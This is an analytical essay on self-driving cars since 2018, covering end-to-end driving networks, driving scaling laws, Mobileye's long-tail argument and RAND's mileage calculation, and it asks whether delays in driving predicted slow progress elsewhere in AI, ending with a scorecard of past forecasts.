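Around the start of 2024, Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end network in version 12 of its driver-assistance software. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that the company had kept separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, it is easier to demonstrate whether to cross a line to give a cyclist more room than to write down how to decide.

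Tesla's network takes camera images and outputs driving commands, without lidar. Much less is public about its structure than about UniAD's, and outsiders do not know what checks Tesla runs alongside it. When the old planner missed a case, an engineer could find and rewrite the code, but with the new system engineers mostly have to change the training data, as Karpathy had described in "Software 2.0" several years earlier.

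Wayve has pursued its 2021 plan with a single large transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and raised $1 billion in 2024. It says one network for the whole driving task adapts more easily to new cities. But its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 the company described an "Emergency Reflex" that it trains in simulation and that can use additional sensors. Understanding AI could not find details of how the safety sub-system works, but suspected that both Wayve and Tesla play down the separate parts of their software because investors like the idea of one simple network.

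### From EMMA to the model in Waymo's cars

Waymo tested the single-network idea in EMMA, which uses a language model to plan the car's path. Hwang and colleagues built it from a small version of Google's Gemini, which accepts images and text. EMMA takes in images from cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions written as numbers. It then outputs the car's future positions as text, one token at a time. A path might begin "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01", where each pair gives metres ahead and metres to the side.

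The team needed no human labels to train on this task, because each recording already contains the path the car took next. Waymo's internal collection had 24 million driving scenarios from 203,117 hours. The team also trained a version to write a short rationale alongside its path, describing the important objects, what they were doing and what the car should do. An automatic system produced the training examples for the rationales, and the rationales improved planning by 6.7 per cent.

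| Planner | Average error over five seconds |
|---|---|
| MotionLM, an earlier Waymo design | 0.696 m |
| Wayformer, an earlier Waymo design | 0.628 m |
| EMMA, trained on the same data | 0.681 m |
| EMMA, with the internal data and a rationale | 0.543 m |

The earlier designs used lidar and carefully prepared maps, while EMMA used only cameras. On nuScenes, starting from Gemini instead of an untrained network cut the average error from 0.37 to 0.32 metres. Learning from text and pictures on the web therefore helped the model drive, at least on recordings.

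Hwang and colleagues explained why EMMA was not ready for the road. It could process only four frames at a time and could not use lidar or radar. Its output was hard to verify because the path it planned was not guaranteed to match the objects it listed or the reasoning it generated. Even a version built for speed produced only three plans a second. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, later called designs of this kind "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

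In October 2024 Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, still spoke of an "opportunity" to build a foundation model for driving, in a post by Waymo (2024). Fourteen months later, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described one. It has three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It is the fast part, for moments such as a child running out from behind a van.
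- A vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane is technically clear, it can signal that the car should turn round.
- A decoder takes the results of both, forecasts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.

Training passes errors back through all three parts, so the system is end-to-end in that sense, but it also outputs objects and road features in a form that engineers can inspect. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to imitate the large "teacher". Waymo then improves the driving through reinforcement learning in simulation, which ChauffeurNet's developers had thought they would need.

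A separate layer of Waymo's onboard software checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks them or risks a collision. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) calls this layer "AI-based", so it is not simply the old hand-written planner. Waymo also still uses detailed maps as an additional input, which helps when visibility is poor. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's "safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has had years to build maps and collect test data.

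| System | What goes in | What comes out | How the company or team trains it | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Six cameras, a turn command | Objects, lanes, forecasts and a path | Labelled recordings, in two steps | Collision optimiser |
| Tesla since version 12 | Cameras | Driving commands | End to end on recorded driving | Not public |
| Wayve | Cameras and, in some parts, other sensors | The car's intended motion | End to end, with some simulation | Vehicle control; safety checks in the 2021 plan |
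| EMMA | Cameras, route command, past positions | A path written as text | Gemini, then recorded driving | Vehicle control |
| Waymo's cars | Cameras, lidar, radar, maps | Forecasts, road features and a path | End to end, then reinforcement learning in simulation | Validation layer |

Researchers have since moved towards the remedy Piekniewski proposed in 2018, which was to have a system predict everything its sensors would detect next. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains a driving network partly on such predictions because recorded actions are a "sparse" signal. Piekniewski had made a similar point about steering commands. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates realistic camera and lidar scenes, though it uses the model for simulation. Piekniewski had identified a real weakness in the 2016 method, but engineers addressed it with more deep learning.

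### Scaling laws for driving

Piekniewski's claim that deep learning did not scale had already proved wrong for language. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested it for driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), using 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. Given five seconds of history, their transformers predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The method closely resembles a language model's, except that each token stands for a small movement instead of a piece of a word.

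The team trained 84 networks, the largest with 118 million parameters, which is about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model. The best loss they could reach with an amount of computing C followed this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows. L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. Part of it may be real uncertainty, since nobody can tell from a car's past movements whether its driver is about to turn left. Baniodeh and colleagues thought the floor might also come from their limited data or from information about the scene that their networks did not receive.

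They also worked out how to divide a larger budget:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much computing, a company should therefore make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. A small network is easier to run inside a car, but the difference also means that driving needs a great deal of data. Some of that data is easy to collect, because a Waymo car also records the vehicles around it. Ten miles of their driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own.

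To test whether a lower loss meant better driving, the team ran the networks in a simulator where other vehicles could respond to them. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computing failed less often. This is some of the best public evidence against the idea that deep learning had reached its limit in planning.

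Baniodeh and colleagues tested only part of the driving task. Their networks received objects, lanes and traffic lights that other software had already identified, so the networks did not have to make sense of camera images. The computing budgets covered little more than a hundredfold range, which the researchers cautioned was too narrow to establish a law for the simulator results.

Nvidia's results from camera images are much less encouraging. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its authors included Mariusz Bojarski, who had worked on Nvidia's network of 2016. The error on recordings kept falling, but more and more slowly:

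| Further improvement | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

The network's size was part of the problem. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with 63 per cent less data. But in a simulator, neither more data nor a larger planning module helped beyond a certain point. With 256 hours of training data, the car still left the road about once a kilometre in highway scenes with hardly any traffic. Naumann and colleagues partly blamed the same build-up of small errors that Waymo had encountered with ChauffeurNet seven years earlier.

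*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that results on recordings improved steadily with more data, but results in closed-loop tests did not improve in the same way. Adding examples of particular situations was valuable, however. In June 2026 *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarised that finding as showing that adding rare scenarios helps more than adding a random sample. Two months later Waymo said that its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, but it gave no new measurements. On this evidence, imitation improves with scale but is still not enough to produce a safe driver, which is consistent with Waymo's decision to add reinforcement learning.

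### Mobileye's argument about the long tail

The most precise recent argument that data alone will not be enough comes from two leaders of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, May 2026) combines the facts that rare driving situations are numerous and that common ones often have several correct responses, of which a recording shows only one.

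Suppose that half of all drivers pass a slow van on a wide road and half wait behind it. A network that has learned these odds perfectly still receives a correction after every example, because each driver did one thing or the other. The corrections cancel out on average, but they leave a remainder that grows with the square root of their number, as in a random walk. This remainder interferes with learning about rarer events.

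Let p be the share of training examples that show a certain rare situation, T the number of training steps and d the number of dimensions of the input. Then, roughly:

signal = pT

noise = √(T/d)

signal ÷ noise = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare situation reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(dp²)

A situation that is ten times rarer therefore takes 100 times as much training. In 2020 Starsky's founder complained that new failures become more expensive to find as they become rarer. In this model the problem is worse than he thought, because the network also has to see a rarer situation more times before it learns it.

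The second step adds up all the rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to i^−β, so a β closer to 1 means a heavier tail. If ε is the share of driving that the network has not yet learned to handle, then:

T ≈ 1/(d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For β = 2, the exponent is 4, so halving ε takes 16 times as much training. For β = 1.25, the exponent is 10, so halving ε takes about 1,000 times as much. Nobody has measured β for driving, so these figures only illustrate how bad the problem could be.

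The essay's most alarming number, that a hundredfold cut in errors would need 10²⁰ times as much data, is less reliable because it uses an exponent of 0.1 from research on language models. Naumann and colleagues measured driving, allowed for some error that more data would not remove, and found an exponent of about 0.4 for the rest. With that exponent, cutting the reducible error a hundredfold would take about 100,000 times as much data. That is still discouraging, and average error doesn't measure rare dangers, but the difference shows how heavily the estimate depends on the exponent.

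The derivation also uses a very small network and assumes that unusual situations are as rare in the training data as on the road. Companies try hard to make them more common in the data, and by the essay's formula, making a situation ten times more common cuts the training needed to a hundredth. Tesla's triggers, Waymo's automatic search for bad driving, and simulated emergencies all add examples of the situations they cover. A model that has learned from the web what a burning car looks like may also need fewer examples from the road.

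Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue against simply collecting more data, but they do not conclude that end-to-end learning is impossible. They end by directing readers to Mobileye's own way around the problem. Their commercial interest is plain, but readers can check the mathematics without trusting them. The mathematics gives good reason to doubt that Tesla or anyone else can reach full autonomy just by recording more ordinary driving.

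### Did deep learning overcome the barrier?

The sceptics of 2018 said that learned systems could not deal with the endless unexpected situations on the road. One reading is that deep learning has since overcome this problem. The planner was the most clearly hand-written part of the driving software in 2018, but in Waymo's cars a learned model now proposes the path. Neural networks also help to interpret scenes that no engineer wrote a rule for. With this software, Waymo has expanded from a quiet suburb to the centres of large cities.

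The other reading is that companies worked around the limits of deep learning. Lidar measures distances that a camera-only network would have to infer. Maps provide information about the road before the car arrives, a limited service area excludes some of the hardest conditions, and staff give guidance when the software has low confidence. On this view, the networks never had to handle the full range of rare situations, because Waymo avoided some of them and referred others to its staff.

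The timing gives the second reading some support. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 and was operating in three cities by 2024, when its foundation model was still described as an "opportunity", so the newest kind of network cannot explain how the service began. The earlier software contained many smaller learned models, such as separate ones for pedestrians and traffic lights, but Waymo has not said when learned models began doing most of the planning.

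Lidar, maps, limited service areas and remote staff cannot explain Waymo's growth by themselves, because Waymo already had all of them in 2018, when it was driving a few vans around Chandler. Improvements in its learned software are the most likely reason the same approach later worked in San Francisco, though Waymo also had newer sensors, better simulators, much more money and years of practice by then. Lidar is not really an alternative to deep learning either, since its points are of little use until a neural network identifies which of them belong to a person.

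The evidence best fits the view that deep learning made part of the difference. It improved enough to do most of the driving in places that companies had prepared for it, which was more than Piekniewski had thought possible. But it has not been shown to do so safely at Waymo's scale without the other supports. Tesla comes closest to testing this, because it now runs some robotaxis in Texas that use only cameras and have no safety monitor on board. However, Tesla also limits where they drive, and a few hundred thousand miles a week is not yet much evidence about rare, serious crashes.

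Several figures would help show how much of the credit belongs to learning, and the companies already have most of them. Waymo could publish how often its validation layer rejects a path the network proposed, and how often the rejected path would have crashed the car in simulation. It could also rerun journeys without the map or the lidar and count the additional failures. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all the sensors together, but gave no numbers. For Tesla, the most useful evidence would be an independent comparison of crash rates, like the one Teoh and colleagues made for Waymo, based on miles driven without a safety monitor.

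Waymo's expansion to new cities also tests whether its networks have learned to drive in general. If they have, cars in Denver should need remote assistance about as rarely in their first months as cars in San Francisco do after years of service, with little new mapping or local training beforehand. If requests for help start high in each city and fall only as Waymo maps the streets and collects local examples, then much of the cars' performance still depends on local preparation.

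## Whether difficulty in driving predicts difficulty in other uses of AI

People who forecast a winter assumed that whatever was delaying driverless cars would also delay other uses of AI. Some critics kept making this argument after 2020, when language models had replaced cars as the field's great promise, and applied it to medicine, software and general intelligence. Whether the argument works depends on how much driving has in common with those tasks.

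### The case for generalizing

In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. Within a week, a driverless car got stuck in concrete. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus treated this as a typical "edge case", his term for a rare situation. He argued that complicated fields have more edge cases, that nobody can list them all in advance, and that they occur in medicine and the home as well as on the road. He therefore expected automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots to disappoint people for years, as cars had.

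A similar problem had already appeared in medicine. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. Waymo's ChauffeurNet had learned the same kind of shortcut when it braked because the car was already braking. Any program that learns from past records can make this mistake, so the sceptics were right that some of the trouble with cars would appear elsewhere.

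Marcus took the argument furthest in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, after Cruise disclosed in late 2023 how much its cars relied on remote staff. Driving had proved this hard despite enormous amounts of data and more than $100 billion of investment. He concluded that hopes of soon building artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, were "likely wildly unrealistic".

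This assumes that a general system has to come after a specialised one. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a special-purpose system may in a sense be harder to build, because it does not emerge from something more general that a company is already doing at scale. Waymo's recent software fits his suggestion, since it now interprets unusual scenes with a model trained with Gemini, a general model that Google had already built.

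Mary Cummings, who had served as senior safety adviser to the federal road-safety agency, drew more practical lessons in 2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots work on the same principles, since both make statistical guesses about what should come next. In one of her examples, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Cummings argued that every learned system needs maintenance as the world changes. She also warned that such systems fail in unpredictable ways, make poor decisions when information is missing, and can cause trouble on a larger scale, as when 20 stalled Cruise cars trapped a driver.

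Most of Cummings's lessons apply well to language models, which also make odd mistakes and go out of date. But the lessons are about which kinds of failure to expect, and are little help in predicting how fast engineers can reduce those failures. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but the insurance institute's later study found that Waymo's cars had fewer than human drivers.

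Google's parent company owned both Waymo and DeepMind, whose AlphaFold 2 succeeded at predicting protein structures within two months of Waymo's limited opening near Phoenix. Both projects were well funded and used neural networks, so the difference in their progress probably had more to do with the tasks than with money or method. This weakens the argument sceptics could make that if a leader in AI could not make deep learning work on the road, smaller companies had little reason to expect success elsewhere.

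### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Karpathy's own version of the argument, from the same interview in October 2025, concerns the distance between a demonstration and a product. In about 2014 he had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars and thought the technology was nearly ready. He came to see progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work:

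failure rate after k nines = 10^−k

total work = k × work per nine

A good demonstration may need only the first nine of reliability, which means working 90% of the time. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there and still had more to gain.

This model is fairly hopeful, because the work grows steadily while failures fall tenfold each time. By contrast, Starsky's founder thought each round of improvement cost more than the last, and in Mobileye's model a situation ten times rarer takes 100 times as much training.

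Karpathy applied the idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out whole tasks, such as writing and running code. He thought software for real users had the same problem as driving, because one mistake could expose the personal data of millions of people.

The best evidence for extending his argument to agents comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One involved web research and handling files, and the other simulated an airline's customer service. They gave each model every task five times and measured how consistent the outcomes were:

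consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of the five attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. The team also tested whether models still worked when tools were faulty or instructions were reworded, and whether they could predict their own errors.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. The models usually handled broken tools, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of a request. The study's two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. Its reliability scores are meant to be separate from accuracy, so a model can make far fewer mistakes and still score only slightly higher. The study supports Karpathy's distinction between a capable system and a dependable one better than it supports any particular estimate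 of how long each additional nine of reliability takes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, gives a rough idea of how long models take to become more reliable at a task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given chance of success. Horizons at 80 per cent success were about five times shorter than at 50 per cent, and both were doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, if the best model completes a task half the time, the best model about 16 months later will complete it 80 per cent of the time. That delay is significant but much shorter than the one for self-driving cars.

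Karpathy soon changed his mind about the pace. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* contrasted this with his scepticism in October. Within a few months of the interview, it was clear that his experience with cars had made him too cautious about coding agents. But a programmer who reviews an agent's code can benefit from it long before the agent is safe to leave alone, so the reversal does not refute the march of nines.

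### How driving differs from translation, coding and protein structure

Driving combines several features that make a learned system hard to develop and sell, and other uses of AI share only some of them.

| | Driving | Translation | Coding | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Injury or death | Usually a misunderstanding | From a failed test to a data leak | Wasted laboratory work |
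| Time to react | Often about a second | Seconds or more | Minutes or hours | Hours or more |
| Where the main computing happens | In the car | Usually a data centre | Usually a data centre | Usually a data centre |
| Training data | Recordings, with few rare events | Text from the web | Public code, which tests can check | About 170,000 known structures |
| Official permission | Needed for driverless services in many places | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Not needed for a prediction |
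| Value when partly reliable | Only with a driver watching | Useful for the gist | Useful if someone checks it | Useful with a confidence score |

The harm an error can do also limits how fast a system can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and *AI as Normal Technology* compares this with the way self-driving cars improved. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero repeated this kind of cycle within hours, but cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand their testing each time. Coding is closer to chess, since an agent can run a faulty program on an isolated machine and learn from the error message.

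A self-driving car's software has to plan several times a second on a computer that fits inside the car, which is why Waymo trains small networks to imitate its large ones. A translation service can use a bigger computer, and its users will wait another second. Karpathy roughly agreed when Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection to the comparison, but added that serving huge numbers of office workers would also limit how much computing each could have.

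Scarce data is a less complete explanation. DeepMind had far fewer protein structures to learn from than Waymo had driving examples. But each structure gives an exact answer, while a recording of driving shows only one of several acceptable choices. The quality of the examples, and whether they include the difficult cases, can matter more than their number.

Regulation probably did little to delay Cruise in 2019, but it matters more once a product works. Zoox needed federal clearance to commercially deploy a car without human controls, while translation companies need no similar clearance to release a new model.

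The last row of the table probably matters most. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks, and fails unpredictably on the rest, may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Carmakers also sold many partly reliable driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A robotaxi should therefore be compared with an agent that changes a bank's software with nobody checking. Popular coding assistants are closer to Autopilot, and their success shows that a technology can earn money before it reaches the standard a robotaxi has to meet.

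METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the speed of progress directly. For software, mathematics and science questions, time horizons were doubling every two to six months. For driving, METR used reports from Tesla owners of how far they drove between disengagements, and converted the distances into driving time. If disengagements occur at a constant average rate, the car has a 50 per cent chance of driving for this long without one:

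time horizon = ln 2 × average time between disengagements

Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, so a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years in driving, compared with 7 to 20 months in the other fields. METR found no field, including driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Owners may use the software mostly where they expect it to work, and Waymo, which METR thought was probably far ahead, does not publish the figures needed. The results for the other fields come from benchmark tests, which are easier to improve on than real work. METR's results also varied widely outside driving. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing about as fast. METR calls AI abilities "jagged" in *Task-Completion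 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and expects the horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so slow progress in one field is a poor guide to the others.

### Moravec's paradox

The forecasters might have expected this from what is now known as Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that evolution has refined animals' perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard mainly because people are not very good at it.

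Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that genes cannot store what the brain knows, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the strengths of the brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's structure and its ways of learning, and it would have improved them most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival. Erdil expects AI to master a skill early if evolution has done little to refine it and developers can supply far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. He therefore predicted that AI would largely automate research, mathematics and programming before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

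Driving is a recent activity, but it relies on the ancient skills of judging distance and movement and guessing what others will do. Erdil also suggests that a skill is probably highly refined if the best performers are not much better at it than the average person. Most adults can learn to drive acceptably, but far fewer can do original mathematics, so by his measure driving should be harder for a machine.

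Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He writes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, because they are dull. They also avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they make no progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the pattern would appear even if there were no general rule. He adds that people cited computer vision as proof of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

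His objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict when a breakthrough in robotics will come. Erdil's predictions about mathematics and programming have done well since 2024, but two successes are too few to show that the paradox holds in general.

Both views weaken the winter forecast. If Moravec was right, slow progress in driving suggests slow progress in robotics but is little evidence about language or mathematics. Piekniewski himself had contrasted programs that won at Go with robots that could not move as well as a one-year-old. If Narayanan is right, no simple rule connects the difficulty of one task with that of another, so progress in driving does not reliably predict progress in any of these fields.

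### Why 275 million miles

Even a car that drives well may be delayed, because its maker has to show that it is safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate was no higher.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of getting through that mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. Cars that are as deadly as human drivers might still have a long lucky run. To be 95 per cent confident that luck is not the explanation, the run has to be so long that such cars would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

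Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, this gives

n ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance without a death. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were about the same as the human rate, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. In Karpathy's terms, a car as safe as a human driver needs nearly eight nines of reliability per mile.

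The benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so it is an imperfect standard for a taxi on city streets. Less serious events are much easier to measure. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show it was no worse by driving about four million miles without an injury. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before launch. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that launching early might save more lives overall by letting the cars improve faster, but might also cause a crash and a public backlash that ended the industry.

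Testing is much easier in other uses of AI. By the same formula, a company needs about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a coding agent fails on no more than one task in 100, and about 3,000 for one task in 1,000. It can run these tests in parallel, without needing twelve years, and a failure uses up only computing time. The test tasks do have to resemble real ones, which is often the hard part.

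### A hypothetical calculation about delays

Bayes' rule shows how much a delay in driving should have changed somebody's opinion of deep learning. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works. Let S be the claim that deep learning as a whole is stalling, and D the observation that robotaxis miss their dates. Then:

P(S | D) = P(D | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)]

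Suppose that someone in 2018 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that deep learning is stalling. If it is, robotaxis will almost certainly be late, so P(D | S) is 0.95. But they will probably be late anyway. Executives set optimistic dates, proof of safety takes years, engineers wrote much of the planning software by hand, and city driving may be hard for reasons of its own. If these put P(D | not S) at 0.80, then:

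P(S | D) = 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.64) ≈ 0.23

The delays raise the probability only from 20 to 23 per cent. The result depends mainly on how likely a delay is when deep learning is healthy:

| Chance of delay if deep learning is not stalling | Probability that it is stalling, after the delay |
|---|---|
| 80% | 23% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 5% | 83% |

The delays would have been strong evidence of wider trouble in deep learning if companies had usually met such dates, or if driving had been an easy application that only poor networks could delay. A sceptic who put the chance of delays without that wider trouble, P(D | not S), at 10 per cent would have been right to expect trouble. But few people who doubted the dates in 2018 could have believed the chance was that low, since many of their reasons for doubt would have applied however well deep learning was doing elsewhere.

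Counting each missed deadline as separate evidence makes the case look much stronger than it is. Ten independent delays, each with the original probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, would raise the estimate from 20 to 58 per cent. But the companies copied one another's optimism and faced similar driving conditions, so once a few had missed their dates, the next failure added little evidence.

The same delays can be strong evidence for the narrower claim that robotaxis are not nearly ready. Suppose someone thinks this claim is as likely to be true as false. If the chance of a delay is 95 per cent when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false, a delay raises the claim's probability from 50 to 83 per cent. Sceptics could reasonably become confident that cars would be late while learning very little about language models.

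Evidence from unrelated fields could test the broad claim better. Suppose that steady gains from larger language models have a 10 per cent chance of appearing if deep learning is stalling and a 70 per cent chance if it is not. Someone who put the chance of a stall at 23 per cent because of the car delays would then lower it to about 4 per cent on seeing GPT-3. The figures are arbitrary, but a result that is much more likely under one possibility than the other should count for more than a result that is likely under both.

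### Deployment and capability

Driving is a better guide to how slowly a working technology can spread. Waymo took three years to get from its first driverless vans to a service open to the public, and six more to reach 15 cities. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that progress in methods, product development and adoption happen at different speeds. Piekniewski treated slow progress on a product as a sign that the method had stopped improving.

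Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They warn against confusing availability with use in other areas too. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A company can copy a model without building another vehicle, and Karpathy said software should spread faster than cars because "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

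Karpathy also thought other uses of AI would raise questions of law, insurance and public acceptance, as self-driving cars had. People have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he expected people to find ways to resist other kinds of AI. He expected those kinds of AI to depend on hidden workers, as robotaxis depend on remote staff. He admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system worked, and California's later figures suggest that Waymo's remote staff do little of the driving. But a company that sells an "autonomous" agent may still employ people to handle difficult cases, and its costs will then depend on how often those people have to help.

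Many companies have avoided the long wait by having a person check the AI's work. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why coding assistants are widely used even though they are not fully reliable. A programmer who has approved hundreds of good changes may stop reading them closely, much as the safety driver in the Uber crash stopped watching the road. But the safety driver had a few seconds to react, while a programmer can take as long as the check requires, run automatic tests, and undo most mistakes afterwards.

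## How the individual forecasts scored

Most of the forecasts made around 2018 about self-driving cars and AI can now be checked. Brooks's are the easiest to check because the tables of predictions he published on 1 January 2018 gave each one a year before which it would not happen, a year by which it would, or the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He promised to review them every January for 32 years. Piekniewski gave fewer dates, but he returned to his forecast of a winter in later posts, including *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (Piekniewski, 2021).

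The table shows how the main forecasts scored as of early December 2026. A car counts as driverless here if no safety driver or monitor is on board, even if remote staff can advise it. Brooks rejects this rule, and some of the verdicts depend on it.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | An AI winter, "perhaps sooner rather than later" | None | Investment fell by 44% from 2021 to 2023, then reached a record in 2025 | Wrong |
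| Piekniewski, November 2019 | No fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none before 2024 | End of 2023 | None | Right |
| Piekniewski, November 2019 | Nothing "really usable" by 2025, and then only after a scientific breakthrough | 2025 | Tesla's taxis still carried staff; Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 | Right for Tesla, wrong for Waymo |
| Piekniewski, May 2021 | Waymo cannot expand beyond a few suburbs | None | San Francisco in 2022, 15 cities by October 2026 | Wrong |
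| Piekniewski, May 2021 | The end of self-driving dreams will still finish off the deep learning boom | None | Neither has ended | Wrong so far |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo was in three at the end of 2024 | Right |
| Brooks, January 2018 | The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by October 2026 | Very probably right |
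| Brooks, January 2018 | A driverless taxi with free choice of stops | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | Mostly wrong |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Popular press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Stories that it had been oversold | Partly right |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, which are deep learning | Right about the date |
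| Brooks, January 2021 | GPT-3 will not be part of any serious product | None | Its successors earn billions of dollars | Wrong |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla crosses the United States by itself | End of 2017 | Tesla dropped the plan | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None | Wrong |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car | 2021 | Ford dropped the plan | Wrong |
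| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several cities | 2019 | Cruise postponed the launch | Wrong |
| Bayesian Investor, December 2019 | AI researchers spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019 | 2024 | Training a leading model now costs billions of dollars | Almost certainly right |

### Piekniewski on Tesla and Waymo

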